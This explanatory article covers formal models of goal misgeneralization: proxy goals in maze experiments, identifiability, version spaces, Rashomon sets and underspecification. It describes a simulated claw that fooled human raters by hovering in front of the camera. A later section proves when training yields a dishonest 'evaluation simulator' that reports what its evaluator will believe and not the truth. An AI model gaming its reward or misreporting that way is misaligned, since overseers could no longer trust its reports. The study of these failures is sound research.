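# Formal models of goal identifiability and goal misgeneralization

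## What it means for training to determine a goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system that did well in training stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. This can happen even when the designer rewarded exactly the right thing, because several goals can require the same behaviour in every training situation. The training data then give no reason to prefer the intended goal. The mathematics of the problem is based on identifiability, the statistical concept of whether unlimited data would leave only one possible answer.

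*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated mouse in mazes by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches a piece of cheese or after 128 steps. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no other reward. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner.

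A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner will take equally short routes through those mazes and collect almost the same reward. They differ only when the cheese is elsewhere: the first mouse finds it, while the second runs to the corner and stays there. "Go to the cheese" is the intended goal, and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning one that favours the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but different behaviour in some others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a similar maze with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

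### The maze in symbols

Researchers write a task like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. In the maze, the state records where the mouse is, and the actions are the four moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the wall layout, the starting square and the position of the cheese separately, as the level $\theta$, which stays fixed for an episode. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state of each level. A reward function $R$, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues also call a "goal", assigns a number to each transition from one state to the next.

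The expected return of a policy adds up its rewards and shrinks the later ones:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a reward loses value with every step of delay. If the shortest path to the cheese takes $d$ steps, the best possible return is $\gamma^{d-1}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 0.914 for cheese ten steps away and about 0.826 for cheese twenty steps away. The regret of a policy is the best possible return minus the policy's own return, $\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$.

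Training draws levels from one distribution, $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$, and deployment draws them from another, $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A policy's return under a distribution is its average return over the levels drawn. Suppose that 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, that every shortest path takes ten steps, and that a corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese by accident. The cheese-seeking policy then averages 0.914 in training and the corner-seeking policy 0.904. If the cheese is always away from the corner in deployment, the cheese-seeking policy still averages 0.914, but the corner-seeking policy averages 0.

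A maze is a distinguishing situation if pursuing the proxy goal in it is suboptimal under the intended goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually creates one. But if walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy earns zero reward, so no policy has any regret and the maze provides no information about which goal the mouse has.

Whether training determines a goal depends heavily on the support of the training distribution, the set of situations to which it gives positive probability. When the cheese lies in the corner in every training maze, the mazes that would distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner fall outside the support, and no number of additional mazes from the same distribution would help. When one maze in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, the evidence exists, but a policy can ignore it and still score very close to the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues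 prove that a policy this close to the maximum can misgeneralize, and that an objective based on worst-case regret would prevent this.

### Identifiability

The underlying idea is general and can be illustrated with two parcels of unknown weights $x$ and $y$ and a slightly noisy scale that can only weigh them together. The readings cluster around 10 kg. A thousand readings determine the total very precisely but not the individual weights, because weights of 2 kg and 8 kg would produce any given reading with the same probability as weights of 7 kg and 3 kg.

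Each candidate value $u$ of an unknown quantity implies a probability distribution $P_u$ over the data. The quantity is identifiable if different candidates always imply different distributions, that is, if $P_u\neq P_{u'}$ whenever $u\neq u'$. Unlimited data then determine it. The total weight of the parcels is identifiable, but the pair of weights $(x,y)$ is only partially identifiable, because the data narrow it down without determining it. Since weights cannot be negative, the remaining candidates are the points with $x+y=10$ and $0\le x\le 10$.

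Only a new kind of measurement, such as weighing one parcel alone, shrinks the segment further. Without one, getting a single answer requires a rule such as "assume they weigh the same". This rule gives a definite result (5 kg each) that the readings neither support nor contradict. Learning algorithms also contain rules of this sort. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

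A goal counts as identifiable if the data determine its reward function up to harmless changes. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the reward function but not the ranking of policies, so the data need not distinguish the doubled version from the original. Langosco and colleagues use a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. Representational unidentifiability is the harmless case, in which two reward functions differ only by a transformation such as rescaling. In experimental unidentifiability, the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would call for different behaviour elsewhere, as with the cheese and the corner.

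### Agents, devices and a formal definition

A mouse that fails to reach the cheese may have the wrong goal, or it may be bad at mazes. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer can describe any physical system either as a device, using a rule from inputs to outputs ("if there is a wall ahead, turn right"), or as an agent, using a function that it optimizes ("get to the balloon"). The two descriptions differ in how well they predict what the system did.

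The agent side of the comparison works as follows. Suppose an agent takes the best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the observer, who does not know $\varepsilon$, averages over all values from 0 to 1. With four possible moves of which one is best at each step, a ten-step path with no wrong moves has probability 1/11 under that goal. A particular ten-step path with five wrong moves has a probability of about 1.5 in a million. The observer repeats this for every candidate goal and takes a weighted average, then does the corresponding calculation for every candidate device. For a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that the system produced, Langosco and colleagues write the two averages as

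$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

where the weights $\eta$ are the observer's prior probabilities for each goal $R$ and each device $d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the test environment, its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate goal, in proportion to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. They call the goal that the policy appears to optimize its behavioral objective.

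Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device depends on the observer. In a small grid with four coloured balloons, Orseau and colleagues found odds of more than 200 million to one that a system running in circles for 25 steps was a device, and odds of more than 900 to one that a system going straight to a balloon was an agent. But their list of possible goals included only the four balloons. If it had also included "keep circling", the first result could have been quite different.

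Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. A smaller number in the two middle columns means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Reaches the true goal? | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: shortest path to a fixed goal square | Yes | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
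| Goal moved, shortest path to the old square | No | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless it meets a memorized route | By luck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the new square | Yes | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Low reward separates the second row from the fourth, and the agent–device comparison separates the second from the third, as intended. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers scripted these trajectories to match each description rather than taking them from trained networks. They also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For their trained agents, they relied on a plausible interpretation of the agents' behavior.

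*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition, which also requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. "Capable" provisionally means that a little further tuning would make the system perform well. Under the agent–device definition, a mouse that runs expertly to the corner but would have to learn from scratch how to reach any other square is a case of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

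An example from the same paper shows why the distinction matters. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When the expert was replaced with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, incurring repeated penalties, and earned far less reward than it would have by standing still.

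### Four things people call "the goal"

Much confusion in this literature comes from using the word "goal" for four different things. The first is what the designer intends, which in the maze is for the mouse to get the cheese. The second is what the reward measures. These two are the same in the maze, but they often differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball and had human approval as its reward. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the human supervisors as if it were grasping the ball.

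Misspecification is a gap between what the designer intends and what the reward measures. The claw is an example, because it scores well on its training reward without doing what the designer wanted. The mouse has a different problem, since its reward is correct but it scores badly when it sits in an empty corner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems. Most formal work sets misspecification aside by assuming that the reward measures what the designer wants.

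"Goal" can also mean whatever an agent's behaviour looks as if it maximizes, and more than one goal may fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved at test time, the agents ran past it to the end. Both "move right" and "go to the tall wall where levels finish" explain this behaviour. Shah and colleagues hold that behaviour consistent with a goal does not imply that the agent represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it.

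In the remaining sense, a goal is something the network represents internally. Ngo and colleagues say a policy has internally represented goals when it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will bring about certain outcomes. In some systems, it is obvious where to look for such goals. The PlaNet agent, for example, predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead and scores the results with a learned model of reward. A single network that maps observations straight to actions has no component designated for scoring outcomes, and Ngo and colleagues leave open how far such networks plan towards goals.

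*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems (2019)* makes the same distinction between a system being optimized *for* something and itself optimizing for something. AlphaGo's go-playing network shows that behaviour does not settle which is the case. Orseau and colleagues note that it plays at a high level even without searching through future moves, so "it wants to win" is by far the shortest description of a purely reactive system. A system may not even have a single goal. The game-playing agents of Langosco and colleagues had one component for choosing actions and another for estimating value, and the two had learned different proxies.

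The formal results mostly define a goal behaviourally, as a reward function that a policy maximizes or behaves as if it maximizes. Applying them to internal representations requires further argument.

### Two questions about identifiability

The identifiability question for training is whether the situations and rewards in the training data determine the goal the learner ends up with. Shah and colleagues describe how the data can leave the goal undetermined. In their description, two settings of a network's parameters both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces then depends on inductive bias and on chance factors such as the network's random initialization.

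"Determine" can mean more than one thing, however. In another of their experiments, an agent received rewards for collecting apples and penalties for colliding with monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was a good strategy. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. The training record contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, since apples earned rewards and shields never did. "Collect shields" therefore doesn't explain the recorded rewards, but pursuing it worked well in training, and that was enough for the agent to learn it.

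In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to infer a goal the system already has from its actions. Whether those actions reveal the goal is a separate question from whether training determines it, and the answers can differ. Suppose the designer scatters the cheese over the whole maze in training, and the mouse learns to seek cheese. Someone who watches it only in mazes with the cheese in the corner cannot rule out that it seeks corners. In the opposite case, training leaves the goal open, and chance or inductive bias leads the mouse to seek the corner. An observer who moves the cheese then finds this out in one run.

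An observer who can design tests can learn much more about an agent's goal than one who can only watch, provided the tests vary a feature that separates the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. An observer could not have learned whether the agent was seeking the colour or the shape just by moving the line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

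## The set of goals consistent with training

One way to study which goals fit a training set is to list the candidates and cross out those that the data contradict. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, did this for rules. His algorithm finds every rule that agrees with a set of positive and negative examples, and he discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. The surviving rules make up the version space. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, defines it for a set of hypotheses $H$ and a set $D$ of training examples, each of which is a case $x$ with its correct label $c(x)$:

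$$VS_{H,D}=\{h\in H: h(x)=c(x)\ \text{for every}\ (x,c(x))\in D\}$$

The chapter's running example is predicting the days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six attributes, such as sky, wind and humidity, describe each day, which gives 96 possible days. There are 973 candidate rules for predicting his enjoyment, mostly of the form "sunny and windy, whatever else". Only six of them fit all four labelled days.

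A goal doesn't label anything, so it needs a different test. Write $\text{OPT}(g,\theta)$ for the policies that are optimal under goal $g$ in situation $\theta$, and $R$ for the training reward. A goal stays on the list if pursuing it is sure to earn the full reward in every training situation:

$$V=\{g: \text{OPT}(g,\theta)\subseteq \text{OPT}(R,\theta)\ \text{for every training situation}\ \theta\}$$

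This test removes the trivial goal that assigns every outcome the same value, because every policy is optimal for that goal, including those that never reach the cheese. An observer who only watches an agent has to use a weaker test, whether the observed behaviour is optimal for $g$, and the trivial goal always passes it. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of observations can rule out a constant reward.

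### Four goals in the maze

Suppose the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which is yellow. It might be seeking the cheese, the top-left corner, the nearest yellow object or the nearest dead end. Whichever goal it has, it takes a shortest route to its target and stays there, and it never passes the cheese on the way to a target elsewhere.

| Maze | Goals it removes |
|---|---|
| A. Cheese in the top-left corner, which is also the nearest dead end; nothing else is yellow | None |
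| B. As A, but with another dead end nearer the start | Nearest dead end |
| C. As A, but with a yellow gem in an open square nearer the start | Yellow object |
| D. Cheese in the nearest dead end, away from the corner; nothing else is yellow | Top-left corner |
| E. Cheese in an open square away from the corner; nothing else is yellow | Top-left corner, nearest dead end |
| F. As E, but with a yellow gem nearer the start | All except the cheese |

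In maze A, all four mice go to the same square, so all four goals stay on the list. Adding more mazes of this kind removes none of them, because the version space is the intersection of the sets of goals consistent with each maze, and each of those sets is the full list. Adding mazes of types B and C would shorten the list, but "top-left corner" would stay on it however many were added, because the cheese is always in that corner.

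If a maze that rules out a goal has positive probability, it will turn up eventually. If one maze in a thousand is of type E, the chance of seeing none is about 37% after a thousand mazes and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand.

A learner can still end up with a goal that is not on the list, as the shield-collecting agent did. In one version of the experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mazes meant to expose the corner-seeker had cheese only within a square region around the corner. Any maze with the cheese even one square away from the corner removes "top-left corner" from the list. Yet for every size of region, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes earned little when the cheese could be anywhere.

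### How many situations it takes

If each new situation removes half of the remaining candidates, only one of $N$ candidates is left after about $\log_2 N$ situations, or about 10 for a thousand candidates and 20 for a million. Mitchell's chapter compares this to the game of twenty questions.

A designer who knows the intended goal can sometimes do better, since maze F removes all three proxies at once. The logarithm matters more to an observer who must find out which goal a mouse has. Suppose the mouse seeks one of eight kinds of object. The observer numbers them in binary from 000 to 111 and builds three mazes, each with a left and a right room. In the first maze, objects whose first digit is 1 go in the left room and the others go in the right. The second and third mazes sort the objects by their second and third digits in the same way. The mouse's three choices of room give the digits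 of its object's number. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes tests of this kind as essentially a binary encoding of the correct hypothesis.

If each maze can hold only one object, the mouse either goes to it or ignores it, and the observer may need seven mazes. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) measures this difference with a test's split constant, the fraction of remaining candidates in the smaller of the two groups the test separates. It is 1/2 for the two-room mazes and starts at 1/8 for the single-object mazes. If the best available test always has a split constant of at least 1/4, finding the right candidate among a thousand takes at most about 24 tests.

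If no test distinguishes between two candidate goals, running more tests can't determine which one the agent has. For example, if the cheese is the only yellow object in the simulator and the designer can't add another, "cheese" and "yellow object" both remain possible goals.

This does not always matter in a new situation. If all the surviving goals call for the same behaviour in a new maze, a mouse with any of them will do the right thing there. Mitchell's chapter makes the same point about Aldo. The six remaining rules give different answers for some days, but where all six give the same answer, the learner can be as confident as if it had found the correct rule.

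### Errors and the choice of candidates

According to the chapter, the version space converges on the right answer if the examples contain no errors and the right answer is among the hypotheses. Both conditions are hard to meet for goals. If a faulty sensor even once gives the reward at the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, exact elimination permanently removes the intended goal. Sets defined by a performance tolerance are less sensitive to such errors, but they keep more candidates.

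Choosing the candidates is a harder problem. Suppose the rule can be any subset of Aldo's 96 days, which gives $2^{96}$ rules, or about $8\times10^{28}$. For any unseen day, each surviving rule can be paired with another survivor that differs only on that day, so exactly half of the survivors predict that Aldo will enjoy it. More examples settle only the days they cover. The same is true of goals if the list of candidates is long enough to include "seek the cheese in these ten thousand mazes and the corner in all others". Mitchell concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it hasn't seen.

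### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about trained agents. It uses causal influence diagrams, which combine causal graphs with the influence diagrams of decision analysis (*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it acts, and the other arrows represent causal influence.

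In a diagram of the maze, the wall layout and the position of the cheese are chance variables, the mouse's route is the decision, and the utility depends on all three. A distribution shift is an intervention that gives some variables new probabilities and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In training, the cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1. An intervention on its position could make the cheese equally likely to be in any square.

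Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from distributions to policies. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions $\mathcal S$, with respect to a utility function $U$, if its policy is optimal under $U$ for every distribution in $\mathcal S$. Such an agent is idealized because it adjusts perfectly to any shift. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If the system is robustly capable and its reward depends on the real weather, it stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other measurements.

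Three definitions follow.

- **Goal-environment ambiguity.** A training environment with distributions $\mathcal S$ is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution in $\mathcal S$.
- **Substantial divergence.** $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$ if there is some distribution on which every policy that maximizes $\tilde U$ is very suboptimal under $U$.
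- **Goal misgeneralization.** An agent goal misgeneralizes on new distributions $\tilde{\mathcal S}$ if it is robustly capable with respect to $U$ on the training distributions, but on $\tilde{\mathcal S}$ it is robustly capable with respect to some other $\tilde U$ and very suboptimal under $U$.

Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner meet the first two definitions. The cheese is always in the corner during training, so the optimal policies for either goal are those that take a shortest route to the corner in the training mazes. A policy's behavior in mazes of probability zero doesn't affect its score, so the two goals have the same set of optimal policies. Once the cheese moves, every optimal corner-seeking policy does very badly at reaching it.

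The definition of goal misgeneralization is looser than it appears because it does not restrict $\tilde U$. A constant utility makes every policy optimal, so an agent that freezes in new mazes would technically qualify. Langosco and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting the candidate goals when they compare agents with devices. The theorem below also avoids it by fixing a substantially divergent $\tilde U$ in advance.

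### Lemma 1

Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. The lemma is that this method may output an agent that goal misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$.

To construct such an agent, the proof takes one that is optimal for $\tilde U$ on every distribution. By ambiguity, its policy is also optimal for $U$ on each training distribution, so the method may output it. By substantial divergence, there is a distribution on which all optimal policies for $\tilde U$ are very suboptimal under $U$. This distribution must lie outside the training set, because the optimal policies for $\tilde U$ and $U$ coincide on every training distribution. On that outside distribution, the agent competently pursues $\tilde U$ but does badly under $U$.

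The argument uses only one direction of the ambiguity, namely that every optimal policy for $\tilde U$ is also optimal for $U$ in training. This is also the condition for a goal to stay in the version space, so the lemma applies to any goal there that substantially diverges from the intended one, even if fewer ways of reaching the corner are optimal under that goal than under the intended one.

### Honest answers

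Friedl and colleagues developed this formalism for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report what it believes, including about facts its developers cannot observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. They prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer. Rewarding correct answers would therefore seem sufficient to train such an agent to be honest.

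The difficulty is that somebody has to judge which answers are correct. Suppose an agent labels code as correct or faulty, and a human engineer rewards labels that match the engineer's own judgement. The agent could learn to report whether the code works, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that for some question the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the engineer's verdict. Suppose 90% of the snippets with a certain pattern are faulty, but the engineer tends to overlook the fault and approves 80% of the snippets with that pattern. The answer "faulty" is probably true but earns an average reward of 0.2, while "correct" earns 0.8. Every agent that maximizes the reward will answer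 "correct", so every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer reached the wrong verdict on a random 10% of snippets, "faulty" would earn 0.82 and still be the better answer.

This is misspecification, as defined earlier, because the reward itself favours the wrong answer. No preference among perfect agents can help, because the honest agent is not one of them. However, the guarantee depends on exact optimality. If only 1% of questions involve the pattern, honesty lowers the reward by an average of 0.006 per question, and a real training run could easily fail to optimise for a difference that small. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, which would be false if someone deployed the code because of the label.

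Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer judges every training snippet correctly but would be wrong about some snippets outside the training set, such as adversarial code with very subtle faults. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the engineer will conclude" then have the same optimal policies throughout training but different ones on the adversarial code. By Lemma 1, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator, which says what the engineer will conclude. The harm depends on the deployment distribution. If the engineer would be wrong about 2% of the deployed snippets, the simulator is still right about 98% of them.

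In the maze, the designer can rule out the corner-seeker by moving the cheese, because the designer knows where the cheese is. But the snippets that would distinguish honesty from simulation are the ones the engineer gets wrong. Adding them to the training set with the engineer's labels changes the setting from that of Theorem 5.2 to that of Theorem 5.1, where the simulator is the certain outcome. The developers therefore need an evaluator who can see more, feedback on something other than the agent's answers, or a training method that happens to favour honesty.

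### Is training indifferent?

The lemma and Theorem 5.2 depend heavily on the premise that training is indifferent between all agents with perfect records. Friedl and colleagues define training as indifferent between two agents if it may output either one, "for all the developers know". Indifference is therefore partly a matter of the developers' ignorance. A method that always produced honest agents would still count as indifferent if nobody had reason to expect that.

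The theorem also shows only that the bad outcome is possible, whether its probability is one half or one in a billion. Counting the goals in the version space doesn't give this probability, because nothing implies that training selects them with equal probability. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, which doesn't follow without the premise. For example, an algorithm might change an agent only when the agent loses reward. If it starts with an honest agent that already answers every training question correctly, it returns that agent unchanged. If it starts with a perfect evaluation simulator, it returns the simulator. The feedback is the same in both cases, so the result depends on the starting point. The theorem doesn't apply to a method whose starting point or inductive bias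 reliably favours the intended goal.

There is good evidence that real training makes some of the goals consistent with it more likely than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents, each with a different sequence of one or two tasks, to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. Training had never rewarded one choice over the other. They assigned each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

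That consistency alone would be compatible with each agent having received a random but coherent goal. The pattern across agents is harder to reconcile with indifference, because shape tended to influence their choices more than colour, and preferences from a first task persisted after training on a second. But the direction of the bias varies between experiments. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line chose by colour, and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference. The bias would have helped a designer who wanted the agent to seek lines in one set of mazes but worked against that aim in the other.

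## Models that perform almost equally well

Trained networks rarely fit their data perfectly, so a list of goals that fit exactly can leave out the one a network ends up with. When 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, requiring an exact fit rules out the corner-seeking mouse, although its average return is only about 0.009 below the cheese-seeking mouse's. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return could produce either mouse.

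The Rashomon set replaces exact consistency with a tolerance $\epsilon$. For a class of models $H$, an average loss $L$ and a best model $h^*$, it is

$$\mathcal R_\epsilon=\{h\in H: L(h)\le L(h^*)+\epsilon\}$$

If the loss is the shortfall in average return, both mice fall within a tolerance of 0.01, but only the cheese-seeker falls within a tolerance of 0.005.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, argue against choosing a tolerance of zero, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment. They suggest a tolerance large enough that the set of models probably includes the one with the best true performance. Hsu and du Pin Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, note that the appropriate tolerance usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ test cases, so halving the tolerance takes four times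 as many test cases.

The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 compared such models to the witnesses in the film *Rashomon*, whose accounts of the same event conflict. Hsu and du Pin Calmon recount that Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He was concerned about how to tell which model's explanation is right when each gives a different account of which variables matter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, responded by measuring a variable's importance across the whole set instead of in a single model.

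### The size and shape of the set

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Parr measured the size of the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit about equally well. Their Rashomon ratio is the volume of this set divided by the volume of the whole model class. They used it to describe the settings in which simple models perform well.

For linear models, the set has a simple shape. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) gives their formula for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

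$$(w-w^*)^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)(w-w^*)\le\epsilon$$

Each row of $X$ holds the features of one training case, and $w^*$ is the best set of weights. The sets of weights that perform almost as well fill an ellipsoid around $w^*$ that is longest in the directions the data constrain least.

Suppose a model predicts the reward on a square from two features, whether the square holds the cheese and whether it is the corner. Only the cheese earns a reward, so $w^*=(1,0)$. In 98 of 100 training cases the square has both features, in one it has only the cheese, and in one it is only the corner. With $\lambda=0$, moving all the weight from the cheese to the corner raises the total squared error by 2. Adding 1 to both weights is a move of the same length, but it raises the error by 394. The data therefore constrain the sum of the two weights much more tightly than how that sum is divided between them.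 If the two features always occurred together, moving weight between them would not change the error at all.

The ratio is less useful for neural networks. Hsu and du Pin Calmon estimated it for networks with millions of parameters and got almost exactly zero every time, because the space of possible models is so much larger than the set. Like the number of goals in a version space, the ratio does not give the probability of any particular training outcome. And a large set may contain only models that agree with one another.

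### Counting conflicting predictions

Marx and colleagues therefore count disagreements directly. They take a baseline classifier $h_0$, usually the one a developer would deploy, and compare it with every other member of the set on $n$ cases. Ambiguity is the proportion of cases on which at least one member disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest proportion of cases on which any single member disagrees with the baseline.

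$$\alpha_\epsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\epsilon}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],\qquad \delta_\epsilon=\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\epsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

For example, ten models might each make a yes-or-no prediction about the same 100 people. If each is wrong about five people, and no two are wrong about the same person, all ten have 95% accuracy. When one model is the baseline, every other model disagrees with it about ten people, the five the baseline gets wrong and the five the other model does, so the discrepancy is 10%. But 50 people receive a wrong prediction from some model, and the models disagree about all 50, so the ambiguity is 50%.

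Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues use this to prove that the discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus $\epsilon$. The ten models reach that limit, since $2\times5\%+0=10\%$. Ambiguity has no such limit, because twenty models of the same kind would cover all 100 people and raise ambiguity to 100%, while the discrepancy stayed at 10%.

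On real data, choosing a different model of nearly equal accuracy can change many predictions. For a dataset used to predict whether defendants will be rearrested, Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best classifier's 32.7%. They found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. When they instead trained 1,100 models with different regularization settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of only 7%. Ordinary retraining can reveal conflicting predictions but can't rule them out.

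Ambiguity doesn't distinguish between one model in a million disagreeing with the rest and an even split. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models that give the less common prediction for that person. It is 0.1 for each of the 50 people in the example. Their $\delta$-ambiguity counts only people whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold $\delta$, so in the example it is zero when $\delta = 0.2$.

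Another problem is that many models output probabilities, and rounding exaggerates small differences. Two models that put the chance of rearrest at 49% and 51% round to opposite answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) deals with this by counting a case only if its estimated risk changes by at least a set amount. Hsu and du Pin Calmon define a measure of spread, the Rashomon capacity, for each case $x$:

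$$m_C(x)=2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\sup_{P}\inf_{q}\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,D_{KL}(h(x)\,\|\,q)$$

Here $P$ assigns weights to the models, $q$ is a compromise forecast, and $D_{KL}$ measures in bits how badly the compromise approximates a given model's forecast. The capacity uses the weights that make the best compromise as bad as possible. With two classes, it ranges from 1, when the models agree completely, to 2, when one model is certain of "yes" and another of "no". Forecasts of 49% and 51% give about 1.0002, and forecasts of 85% and 10% give about 1.37.

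### Retraining with a different seed

These measures describe the set of good models but not which of them a training run will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies that question in ordinary machine-learning pipelines. It calls a pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper argues that if a model fails in deployment because its training data rewarded the wrong thing, identically trained models should show the same defects. If the defects vary from run to run, the data did not determine which behavior the model would learn.

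The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ the fitting procedure started from.

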